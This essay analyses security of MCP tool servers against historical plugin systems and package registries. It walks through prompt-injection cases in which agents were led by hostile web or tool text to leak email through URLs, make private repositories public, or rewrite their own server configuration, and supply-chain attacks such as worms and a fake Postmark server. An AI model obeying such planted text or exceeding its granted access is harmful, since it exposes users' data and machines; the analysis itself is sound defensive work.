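An MCP host could treat each tool server as a separate origin. A remote server has a web address, which already includes a scheme, host and port. A server on the user's machine has no such address, but the host could identify it by the program it starts. The host would then label each result with its server and ask the user before sending that data to another one. This rule would have caught only some of the attacks on MCP agents described earlier:

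| Attack | Where the data went | Would the rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number-adding tool | From the user's files to the tool server | Yes |
| Supplier bank-detail check | From the company's invoices to an outside tool | Yes |
| WhatsApp messages | From the WhatsApp server back to the WhatsApp server | No |
| GitHub issue | From the GitHub server back to the GitHub server | No |

The rule would also interrupt harmless tasks. If an agent reads a meeting's city from a calendar server and asks a weather server for the forecast there, it passes the city's name from one server to another.

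The GitHub attack has the same problem as the social network example, since one server handles both private files and strangers' posts. Labelling each result would help. The server has a record of who wrote each issue and which repositories are private, and it returns issues and files as separate records. It could mark the stranger's issue as untrusted and list the owner as the only permitted reader of the private files. This should be easier than labelling a web page, where outside scripts can change the content at any time. MCP tools also tend to have more specific effects than a click, which suits the rules in CaMeL and FIDES.

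The WhatsApp attack is harder to stop because the malicious text was in a tool description. The model needs the descriptions to choose a tool, so hiding them behind variables would make the tools unusable. If the host treated every outside description as untrusted, the whole context would be untrusted from the start, and the user would have to approve each message or purchase. The host could instead pin each description the user approves and treat it as trusted, but it would then also trust any description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

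The host also has to decide which servers' labels to trust, because a malicious server can label its own text trustworthy. SPIDES avoids this by ignoring labels from sites that aren't on the user's list. An MCP host could do the same, but the user would then have to judge which servers to include.

Chrome already has a simpler rule for material that has no web origin. Parker writes that Chrome separates tool calls that read from those that write, and checks that each call suits the task. The rule works without labels from the server, but it doesn't let the browser tell a stranger's GitHub issue from the owner's notes.

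## Running other people's tools inside the host

Origins and labels control only data that passes through the host. In MCP's local launch mode, stdio, the tool server is an ordinary program on the user's machine, so it can open files and contact other computers without going through the host.

Software companies have used two methods to run other people's code inside their products. One is to identify the code's author and let the user decide whether to trust that author. The other is to limit what the code can do. Identifying the author is simpler and doesn't restrict the code, but users can't tell from an author's name what a program does. Limits protect users even when the author is unknown, but useful programs keep needing exceptions.

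### ActiveX and the signed publisher

Microsoft chose identification for ActiveX, which it brought to the web with Internet Explorer 3 in 1996. An ActiveX control was a small program that a web page could install and run, for example to play video. The signing system, Authenticode, worked like this:

1. The publisher proved its identity to a certificate authority, such as VeriSign, and received a certificate.
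2. The publisher signed the control.
3. When a page called for the control, the browser checked that the signature matched the file and showed the user the publisher's name.
4. If the user clicked to accept, the control ran as machine code with all the user's rights.

*Die Datenschleuder* (1997), the magazine of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, explained that those rights covered the whole machine on most versions of Windows at the time.

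A valid signature showed who had published a control and that nobody had altered it since, but it did not limit what the control could do. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a properly signed control that shut down the computer of anyone who ran it. The identity check could also fail. In January 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

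Users could also set the browser to treat all commercial publishers as trustworthy instead of deciding about each one. The Chaos Computer Club ridiculed this option, which gave full control of the user's machine to every company that could get a certificate.

### A bank transfer from a web page

On 28 January 1997, members of the club demonstrated the danger on German television. Weber-Wulff (1997), in *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN*, describes the attack:

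1. The victim visits a web page, which installs an ActiveX control.
2. The control looks for Quicken, a popular program for managing personal finances.
3. It adds a transfer to Quicken's list of pending payments.
4. The victim later sends the list to the bank, with a PIN and a one-time transaction number. The bank treats the list as one transaction and carries out every transfer on it.

The bank's authentication worked as intended, since the right customer had entered the right codes but hadn't noticed one of the payments. Weber-Wulff and her class at a Berlin technical college discussed requiring a separate code for each transfer, but rejected the idea because banks issued only 50 codes at a time and many small companies paid their bills in batches. Their only solution was to stop browsers from running any control without explicit authorization, which would have defeated part of ActiveX's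 purpose.

Brad Silverberg, a Microsoft vice-president, replied that Internet Explorer refused unsigned controls by default, and the club's control was unsigned. The demonstration therefore showed what any control could do once it was running, signed or not, but didn't show that signing had failed. The club complained that the broadcast had blamed Quicken instead of ActiveX, although a control could operate any program on the machine.

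Fred Cohen, who wrote one of the first computer viruses, answered Silverberg point by point in a letter that the club reprinted. He wrote that anyone could get a signing key without proving good intentions, and that thieves could steal one from a legitimate company. He also expected users to switch the prompt off to get easier access to popular programs. Silverberg's best argument was that most useful programs need broad access to the computer, and he predicted that many Java programs would have to leave their sandbox to get it.

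Microsoft also opened a security advice page and warned users to be cautious about what they downloaded, according to American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*.

### Java's sandbox and the end of ActiveX

Sun Microsystems' Java instead limited what the code could do. A Java applet, a small program in a web page, ran in a sandbox where it couldn't read the user's files and could connect only to the server it came from. Java had bugs that let applets escape the sandbox, but Sun could fix them. The club distinguished these bugs from ActiveX, which had no sandbox and which it called a "bug by design".

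Silverberg was right about the exceptions. In 1997 Sun let signed applets leave the sandbox, and users then had to make much the same decision about whether to trust a publisher's name. Attackers also kept finding holes in the sandbox's boundary, which was large and complicated. By January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security was advising people to turn Java off in their browsers, and browser makers dropped it over the following years.

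Honest publishers caused trouble for ActiveX too, because any website could try to exploit a bug in a control that was already on the machine. Microsoft could block a faulty control with a setting called a kill bit, and in July 2009 it had to do so for one of its own video controls. Over the years it also added limits that the original design lacked:

- In 2004, an update to Windows XP stopped pages from opening the installation prompt by themselves. The user first had to click a bar at the top of the page.
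- In 2006, Internet Explorer 7 turned off most of the controls already on a machine until the user allowed them. On Windows Vista, the browser also ran with fewer rights than the user had.
- In 2009, Internet Explorer 8 let users approve a control for a single site.
- In 2015, Microsoft released a new browser, Edge, without ActiveX.
- In 2022, Microsoft retired Internet Explorer for most users. Edge kept a compatibility mode that still runs ActiveX for old business sites.

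Microsoft took 19 years after the first signed ActiveX controls to release a browser without them, largely because companies had built internal sites that needed ActiveX. In South Korea, banks and online shops used it to deliver their security software.

### Browser extensions and their permissions

Google chose to limit Chrome's extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. The developer lists the permissions an extension needs in a file called a manifest, and Chrome warns the user about the serious ones before installation. This works well for an extension that needs very little access. But a password manager has to find login forms on any site, so Chrome warns that it can read and change the user's data on all websites. That includes the user's email and bank account, and the same-origin policy doesn't stop an extension with this permission from moving data between them.

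Chrome also updates extensions automatically. If a new version requires more serious permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, but it gives no warning when a new version uses its old permissions for a new purpose. This rewards developers who request broad access at the start. It also makes a popular extension valuable to a criminal, who can take it over and inherit every permission its users have granted.

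Some attackers buy a browser extension that people already use. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it to an unidentified buyer. Google removed it as malware in February 2021, when it had about two million users.

Some attackers steal a developer's access, as happened to the data-security company Cyberhaven on 24 December 2024. An employee received an email, supposedly from Google's extension store, saying that Cyberhaven's extension had broken the rules. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee authorized an outside app to manage the company's extensions. OAuth lets an approved app act without the user's password or multi-factor authentication, so neither protected the account. The attackers uploaded a malicious version of the extension, which passed Google's review and stayed in the store for about 25 hours. The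 extension had around 400,000 users, and the new code could steal their cookies and login sessions, particularly for Facebook advertising accounts. Researchers connected the same campaign to more than 30 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total.

Google's largest reform was Manifest V3, which it proposed in 2018 and began accepting in 2021. It finished switching off older extensions in mid-2025. The reform made two main changes to security:

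- An extension has to include all its code in the package that Google reviews. It can no longer download more code later.
- Most extensions can no longer intercept and block web requests themselves. They give Chrome a list of rules, and Chrome does the blocking.

The first rule closed an obvious way around the review, but it would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack, because the malicious code was in the package. The second rule lets a simple ad blocker work without seeing which pages the user visits, but it also limits the number and kind of rules. The developer of uBlock Origin, one of the most popular ad blockers, offered a less capable version for Manifest V3. Manifest V3 therefore severely restricted some honest developers, but it kept the most dangerous permission, the broad access that lets an extension observe requests and read pages.

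### Several companies' plugins in one conversation

OpenAI began offering plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin connected the model to an outside company's service, such as a travel site or a document reader, and users could turn on up to three in a conversation. The plugins ran on the companies' own servers, so unlike ActiveX controls they had no direct access to the user's machine, but they shared the model's context.

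In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how one plugin could lead ChatGPT to misuse another:

1. The user turned on a plugin that read web pages and a second one that had access to the user's email.
2. The user asked ChatGPT to summarize a page on which Rehberger had placed instructions.
3. ChatGPT followed the instructions and used the second plugin to retrieve an email.
4. It then put a summary of the email in a web address and had the first plugin open that address, which delivered the summary to Rehberger's server.

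He called this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an attack on websites. Neither plugin was malicious. In another demonstration, a web page caused ChatGPT to make a user's private GitHub repositories public through a coding plugin. OpenAI removed that plugin from its store.

OpenAI closed the plugin system in the spring of 2024. Its replacement, custom GPTs, let a builder combine instructions with connections called actions. This reduced the mixing, since one builder chose all the actions in a GPT. OpenAI also changed the confirmation prompt so that a builder could mark an action as consequential. ChatGPT would then ask the user to confirm every use and hide the "always allow" button. If the builder didn't mark an action either way, ChatGPT treated it as consequential unless it only fetched data.

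The default was sensible, but a request that fetches data can also carry private data out in its address, as Rehberger's attack had shown. The builder could also override the default, even though the prompt was supposed to be a check on the builder. The separation between companies' tools didn't last. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT, which are built on MCP and again let several companies' tools work in one conversation.

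### How MCP starts a local server

A local tool server has more power than any of these plugins. To install one, the user or the host adds an entry to a configuration, which names a program and its arguments:

```json
{
  "command": "python",
  "args": ["myapp.py"]
}
```

Most hosts pass this command to one of MCP's official SDKs, which runs it and connects to the program it starts. OX Security, an Israeli security company, showed that the SDK doesn't check beforehand whether the command will start a tool server. If the command starts some other program, the SDK reports an error, but only after the program has run.

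OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which the company published in April 2026, calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The behaviour does no harm when a developer writes the command. It becomes dangerous when the command comes from someone else, and OX found several ways for that to happen:

- LangFlow, a tool for building agents that belongs to IBM, lets people add MCP servers through a web page. Anyone who could reach the page could get a session token without logging in, and could then add a local server with any command.
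- Letta AI, a commercial platform, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its own servers still accepted local ones. The researchers logged in, changed the connection type in a request and ran a command on the company's production machines.
- Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs accepts another command as an argument, so the researchers got past the check in one step.
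- Windsurf, an AI code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists its MCP servers. Malicious text from a website led the agent to add an entry, and Windsurf ran the new command immediately.

OX says the Windsurf attack needs no user interaction, although its account begins with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's site. The user did not have to approve the change.

The exposure estimates are much weaker than the demonstrations. OX counts more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The downloads include software that only runs commands its developer wrote, which OX presents as the intended use. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX extrapolated the 200,000 from the 7,000 servers it found. A server that uses only stdio has no network address, so those 7,000 are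 presumably web applications that can launch a stdio server. The count doesn't show how many of them let a stranger choose the command.

The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users, found 915 LangFlow installations on the open internet, and made more than 30 reports to developers. At publication, OX's list of ten affected products showed three as patched.

### Who is allowed to write the configuration

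OX repeatedly urged Anthropic to change the SDKs. OX says that Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", described the launch mode as a secure default and held developers responsible for checking inputs. VentureBeat found that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on record, and the company didn't answer the outlet's request for comment.

That answer presumably rests on the purpose of local launch, which is to start programs on the user's own machine. Anyone who can edit the configuration therefore already has permission to run programs there. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies the same reasoning to servers. A malicious local server can already run any code once the host has started it, and the policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox".

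This is correct for a desktop app with one user. In OX's cases, web applications let strangers write the configuration, and Windsurf let a model write it after reading a stranger's text. The developers had used local launch outside the setting it was designed for, as happened with UPnP.

Carter Rees, an executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure stops being a developer's mistake when so many independent projects repeat it. That is a good reason to change the SDKs even if they work as intended, though not every fix would necessarily help.

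Launching a server locally also has a security advantage. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that starts the server. A local server that communicates over the network is easier to expose by mistake. In June 2025 the security company Backslash found hundreds of MCP servers that anyone on the same local network could reach.

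### What OX's fixes would have broken

OX proposed four changes, listed in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*: launching servers only from a manifest, restricting the permitted commands, requiring developers to opt in to a "dangerous mode", and having marketplaces demand signed manifests from identified developers. The first three concern the launch itself, but the last depends on how people find servers.

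A manifest would describe a server package in a fixed format, and the SDK would start the server from that description instead of accepting any command. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow and Letta AI, provided strangers couldn't also supply manifests. It would also have broken existing configurations and required developers to package even a private ten-line script before connecting it, although MCP was designed to make such connections quick.

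People write MCP servers in many programming languages and start them with general-purpose programs such as Python. A list of permitted commands that left out these programs would exclude most servers, but including them would let an attacker run almost anything, as the Flowise bypass showed.

A commenter who develops agent software raised a more basic objection under the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. If an attacker controls both the launch command and the server, restricting the command achieves nothing, because the attacker can move the malicious code into the server. This argument is decisive against relying on command checks to stop malicious servers, but it is weaker for LangFlow, where the attacker had no server on the machine and needed only to choose the launch command freely.

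The dangerous-mode setting would have broken the least. A developer whose app accepts commands from users would have had to add one line, and reviewers could have searched for that line. But the SDK receives only a finished command, which doesn't show whether a developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form. The SDK would therefore have had to require the setting for every command outside a preset list, and many developers would have turned it on out of habit. The setting would still have been worth adding, because it takes little work and would have warned developers as they made the mistake.

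A change to the official SDKs would protect a project only after that project adopted the new version, although OX argues that it would instantly protect every project built on them. The SDK maintainers can act quickly, since Kale reports that all four leading SDKs supported the July 2026 specification by the end of its first day.

### What has changed since

In January 2026, nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio. OX's researchers said the update "didn't fix anything". VentureBeat found no change to the launch mechanism by 1 May. The main security changes in the July 2026 specification were to authorization and sessions. In late September, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) still described a supply chain in which each project had to be patched individually.

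MCP had one relevant rule before OX began its research. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) addressed hosts that install a local server with one click, sometimes without showing the user what will run. Under the rule, the host must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user's approval. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such prompts.

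Delimarsky acknowledged that users may approve malicious commands anyway and that attackers can make a command look legitimate. Even an ordinary launch command often gives only the name of a package to download and run, so a careful reader learns nothing about the code inside. An ActiveX prompt had the same weakness, but at least the browser had verified the publisher's name.

The rule also covers only part of the problem, because the current guidance applies it to one-click installation, while the Windsurf attack worked by changing a file. The guidance requires hosts to show a prompt but only recommends that they run the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. MCP's maintainers have been willing to impose binding rules on how a host starts programs. The same guidance forbids clients to open a login page by passing its address to a shell, because a malicious address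 could contain a command.

The guidance also warns about web applications that control a separate service for launching local servers, the arrangement behind several of OX's cases. An attacker who takes over the web page can run commands on the machine. Here too, the guidance recommends sandboxing and extra authorization but does not require them.

### Approvals that cover too much

Hosts also ask the user for approval each time before an agent uses a tool. Most let the user approve all later uses, because giving permission for every file soon becomes tiresome.

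OX tested the "always allow" option in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Muncaster reported the result. A malicious MCP server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, and received them without another prompt. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour of an always-allow grant, and that the model's detection of malicious content was a best-effort check and "not a security boundary".

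OX used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old model by September 2026. A newer model might have refused the second request, but the permission would have been the same. Anthropic's answer also fits the test results on prompt injection. But if the model isn't a security boundary, the approval has to be one, and this approval evidently covered much more than the file the user had seen. A narrower approval could apply to one folder or expire at the end of the task. The host could also exclude files such as `.env` from any standing approval, much as ChatGPT hid the "always allow" button for consequential actions.

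Logins have a similar problem. Some MCP servers act as a go-between for another company's service and use one client ID there for all their users' apps. The *Security Best Practices* guidance explains how an attacker can exploit this if the go-between doesn't get its own consent for each app:

1. The user connects a legitimate app and approves access on the other company's login page. The login server stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
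2. The attacker registers a malicious app with the go-between and sends the user a link.
3. The login server sees the same client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
4. The go-between sends an authorization code to the attacker's app, which exchanges it for an access token.

The user approved one app, and the login server applied that approval to another. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires go-betweens to record consent separately for each app and to check it before contacting the other company's login server. Tool approvals should work the same way, applying only to the tool and the kind of data that the user saw.

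### The closest precedent

Local tool servers most closely resemble ActiveX, because the user approves a program once and it then runs with all the user's rights. Chrome extensions, by contrast, must declare their permissions, and ChatGPT's plugins ran on someone else's computer. Local tool servers also share a model's context with other companies' tools, as plugins did, so they combine the risk of cross-plugin attacks with full access to the machine.

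MCP is weaker than ActiveX in that launching a local server doesn't require a signature or any other proof of who wrote it. It is safer in that a person normally has to choose to install a server, whereas any web page could present an ActiveX control. This makes a local server more like ordinary desktop software, which also runs with the user's rights, except that an agent decides when to use the server and what to send it, after reading text from strangers.

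MCP's Security Interest Group is considering how a server could prove its identity before a client uses it. According to Model Context Protocol, the options include signed assertions. Signatures would help users avoid impostors, but a signed server with full rights could still do harm, as signed ActiveX controls could in 1996.

Limits would be easier to add to MCP than they were to ActiveX. The host starts the server, so it can run the server in a sandbox without any change to the protocol. In October 2025 Anthropic released an open-source tool that can restrict a local MCP server's access to files and the network. Some servers would need exceptions. A coding tool, for example, has to change the user's project and run programs, but it rarely needs the user's private keys. If hosts used a sandbox by default, a server would have to request any exceptions, and the user would have a specific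 request to approve.

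## How tools are found and updated: package registries and tool server registries

A host that starts a local tool server often has only a package's name. An installer looks up the name in a package registry, a public catalogue of software, then downloads and runs what it finds. Li and Gao found in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) that most developers who write MCP servers in JavaScript publish them on npm, the language's main registry. Python servers usually come from the PyPI registry.

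The path from a name to running code has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a package under any name that nobody has taken.
2. A user searches for a tool and picks a name.
3. The installer downloads that package and its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation.
4. When the developer publishes a new version, the installer updates to it, often without asking.

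Attackers have found a way in at each step.

### Lookalike names

In July 2017 someone uploaded about 40 packages to npm with names similar to those of popular packages. One of them, crossenv, imitated cross-env, a tool for managing a program's settings. The copy did the same job as the original but also sent the attacker the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Later that year npm began to refuse new names that differed from existing ones only in punctuation.

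That rule does little for tool servers, because their developers add labels to a product's name in no fixed way. A server for the web-scraping service Firecrawl could plausibly be named firecrawl-mcp or firecrawl-mcp-server. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages that shared a base name and differed only in such labels, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers. Many of these packages are probably honest, since two people can easily write a server for the same product, but users can't tell from the name which one the company made.

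The security company UpGuard (2026) took 43 brand names from verified MCP servers and found that each official server had between 3 and 15 unverified servers using the same brand. It also found misspelled server names in 18,000 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. The misspellings are weak evidence of danger, because the name in such a file is usually just a label, and the launch command or web address determines which server the host uses.

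Lookalikes would matter more if agents chose their own tools. Gooding (2025), in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, quotes Anthropic's Mahesh Murag describing an agent that has no information about the monitoring service Grafana. When the user mentions Grafana, the agent searches a registry, finds an official server, installs it and runs the task. A person installing the server might notice an unfamiliar publisher, but the agent would need a reliable sign of which server is official.

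### A public package in place of a private one

Companies also write packages for their own use and keep them in private registries. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how a stranger could replace them:

1. He found the names of private packages in code that companies had made public, such as scripts on their websites.
2. He uploaded his own packages to public registries under the same names, with very high version numbers.
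3. Some companies' installers checked both the private and the public registry and took the higher version.
4. His code ran inside the company's network and reported back which machine it was on.

This worked at more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, which permitted such tests. It did not require anyone to mistype a name or trust a stranger. Companies can prevent it by configuring the installer to fetch each private package from a specified registry, or by putting private packages under a prefix that only the company can use. npm had offered such prefixes since 2014, but each company had to adopt them.

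### A trusted maintainer replaced

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small npm package with about two million downloads a week, but had stopped using it himself. In 2018 a stranger offered to maintain it, and Tarr gave them the right to publish. In September the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which soon contained encrypted code. The code became active only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to users' money. That narrow target helps explain why developers didn't discover the code until late November, more than two months after the dependency was added.

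The stranger had a valid account and Tarr's permission, so stricter login requirements would have made no difference. Developers who had never heard of flatmap-stream received it through an ordinary update.

### A worm that publishes itself

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, combined installing and publishing in one loop:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and its install script runs with all of the developer's rights.
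2. The script searches the machine for access tokens and keys, and posts them in a public GitHub repository.
3. If it finds a token for npm, it publishes infected versions of the packages that the token can change.
4. Other developers install those versions, and the loop starts again.

GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages infected by a worm. A second version of the worm infected nearly 800 packages in November. The Morris worm of 1988 also spread partly by using permission that one machine already had to log in to another.

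Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, argues that these worms went from novel to ordinary during 2026. One of them, ChainDrop, struck npm in August. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on the security firm StepSecurity, counts 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages. Another firm, Aikido, found more than 1,300 infected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the affected packages together have two billion installs a month. That figure describes their normal traffic and doesn't show how many people installed an infected version.

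ChainDrop also wrote itself into the settings files of Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on the machine. These files can contain launch commands, as in the Windsurf attack.

### Four defences, and what got past them

The registries' main defences arrived in this order. The PyPI percentages come from the registry's own review of 2025.

| Defence | Introduced | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
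| Two-factor login | npm 2017, PyPI 2019 | Compulsory for npm's most-used packages in 2022 and for all PyPI publishers in 2024 |
| Signed build records | npm 2023, PyPI 2024 | Optional; 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025 |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | PyPI 2023, npm 2025 | Optional; more than 20% of PyPI file uploads in 2025 |
| Delayed installation | pnpm (another installer for npm packages) 2025, npm 2026 | Optional; no reliable figure |

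Two-factor login stops a thief who has only a maintainer's password. Few npm users turned it on while it was voluntary; GitHub reported a figure of 6.44% in May 2022. Requiring it also left a gap, because release software runs without a person to enter a code. npm therefore issued tokens that skipped the second factor, and Trent notes that the worms specifically search for those tokens.

A signed build record is a statement from the service that built a package, and it identifies the source code and build instructions used. Users can check it to confirm that the package was built from the public code and not supplied by an attacker. Many users never check, and as long as most packages lack a record, a missing one is little evidence of tampering.

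Registries offer a method called trusted publishing, which doesn't require maintainers to store a token. The maintainer tells the registry which automated workflow may publish a package, and the registry gives that workflow a short-lived credential. After the Shai-Hulud worm, GitHub cancelled npm's old tokens, which never expired, and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days.

ChainDrop got past this defence at its first step. The attackers took over the release process of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week, and published a malicious version through trusted publishing. npm received a valid credential from the right workflow. A signed build record would also have been accurate, because the package had come from keyv's release process.

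Delayed installation doesn't depend on the publisher. The installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as a week, in the hope that someone will have found a malicious release by then. The delay also holds back urgent repairs unless the user makes an exception. It works well against a worm that is noticed quickly, but a week's wait doesn't help with a package that goes unnoticed for months, and it would not have stopped event-stream. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes attackers who had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

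Some installers have also stopped running install scripts by default, but this does not stop malicious code that runs when someone uses the package normally. A worm that hit npm and PyPI together in September 2026 worked this way, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*.

### How the official MCP registry verifies names

Model Context Protocol (2025) launched an official registry of tool servers as a preview on 8 September 2025. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, recorded its growth from 3,510 servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July. The registry was still a preview in late November 2026.

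The registry holds no code. Each entry points either to a package in another registry or to the web address of a remote server. For a developer called Alice, a shortened entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather-server",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any city",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [
    { "registryType": "npm", "identifier": "weather-mcp" }
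  ]
}
```

Alice has to prove she has the right to use the name before she can publish the entry. If she logs in through GitHub, she can use names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A company can use its web domain instead, according to Model Context Protocol. It places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signs its login with the matching private key. The owner of example.com can then publish under `com.example/`.

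The registry also checks that Alice's npm package contains the server's full name in a field called `mcpName`, according to Model Context Protocol. She can't add that field to someone else's package, so she can't list that package as her own.

This is safer than how npm started. Every server has the kind of prefix that would have protected the companies in Birsan's test, and a stranger can't publish under a company's domain without taking control of it. But the check confirms only who controls an account or domain. Anyone can open a GitHub account under a company's name followed by "tools", and the registry will correctly confirm that the account's owner published the server. UpGuard found no clear mark in the registry to help an ordinary user tell a company's server from a hobbyist's.

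The checks have needed repairs. Ordinary members of a GitHub organization could once publish under its name, but the MCP registry now allows only owners to do so. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the check on container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. If the outside registry holding an image rejected a request because it had received too many, the MCP registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. The harm was limited because publishers could use the flaw only to list someone else's image under their own name, not to impersonate another publisher.

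Stolen credentials are a danger here, as on npm. Anyone with an organization's registry token can overwrite every server under that organization's name, and by default anyone who can change the repository that stores the token can get it. Model Context Protocol suggests that a reviewer approve each release. This is sound advice that would also make an attack like the one on keyv harder, but publishers don't have to follow it.

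### The checks it left to others

In May 2025 Tadas Antanavicius, who led the early work on the registry, said the team was deferring "source code scanning, tool poisoning countermeasures, etc." to later versions (quoted in full in Gooding's article). The current Model Context Protocol documentation leaves scanning to the package registries that hold the code and the marketplaces that copy the official registry's entries and present them to users.

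Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. There are good reasons for moderating so lightly. The registry is a community project with few people to review submissions, and npm already scans packages for malware. Marketplaces also have different users, so a bank's private catalogue can be much stricter than a hobbyist's.

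The arrangement depends on the other two groups doing the work. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented got past npm's scanning in four package releases. The marketplaces did worse when OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 of them. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

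GitHub's registry is also small. UpGuard counted 57 entries in it in April 2026, compared with more than 3,500 on the marketplace Smithery and more than 17,000 on MCP.so. Smithery gives official servers a badge, but only 8% of a sample of 847 had one. Users who want a wide choice therefore have to rely on a catalogue that few people have reviewed.

Automatic scanning would be cheaper than human review, but scanners' results differ widely. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study that found that existing scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky and that those warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A marketplace that blocked every server flagged by the existing scanners would be almost empty, and users would soon learn to ignore such frequent warnings.

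Removals also reach users slowly. The maintainers remove a server by marking its entry as deleted, but each marketplace then has to notice the change and act on it. The package stays on npm until npm removes it too, so Model Context Protocol's guidance is to report a malicious server to both the registry and npm.

### The fake Postmark server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. It published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had never put that server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free there. Someone took the name, copied Postmark's code and published it. The security company Koi reconstructed what followed:

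1. The first 15 versions worked properly. Developers recommended the package and built it into their daily work.
2. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code. It put the developer's own address in the blind-copy field of every email.
3. A user asked an agent to send a message. The agent called the tool with the right recipient and text.
4. The server added the hidden recipient and passed the email to Postmark, which delivered both copies. The agent received a report of success.

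A confirmation box would not have helped, because it shows what the agent sends to the server, and the server added the extra address afterwards. A sandbox probably would not have stopped the theft either, because the server had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the stolen copies went out through Postmark too.

Koi says its software flagged the change in behaviour. When its researchers contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies that people had already installed kept stealing email. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and called it impersonation.

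The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of those 300 organizations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, little more than a week's worth at Koi's rate. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated copying, so 300 organizations is probably too high.

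Of the registries' defences, delayed installation would have come closest to stopping the theft. ThaiCERT dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from 26 September. A one-week delay would have ended two days before that entry, but a two-week delay would have been long enough. Two-factor login and short-lived credentials would not have helped, because the thief was the package's rightful publisher.

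The official MCP registry opened nine days before the malicious version came out. Its name check would have prevented the fake server from being listed under Postmark's domain, which would have given a careful user a clue. But the registry would still have accepted the server under the developer's own GitHub name, and version 1.0.16 would have passed the same checks as the 15 versions before it.

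### Addresses that anyone can buy

A remote server's registry entry contains a web address, which can outlive the server behind it. In September 2026 OX Security published a study of 15,465 listed MCP servers, the same report that contained its always-allow test. The listings shared 5,095 different host names. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an account by the OX researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, gives these results:

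| Finding | Share of host names |
|---|---:|
| Located outside the United States | 15.6% |
| No longer lead to any machine | 2.3% |
| Run through a service for sharing a personal computer over the internet | 0.45% |

Bustan says the servers came from five registries, while Muncaster names three: the official one, GitHub's, and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline.

OX presents the first finding as a governance problem, since a company may have promised to keep its data in certain countries. MCP has no way to express such a rule. But being in Germany or Japan doesn't make a server dangerous, and only 37 of the host names were in China or Russia. An operator can also move a server at any time, so a location check can soon go out of date.

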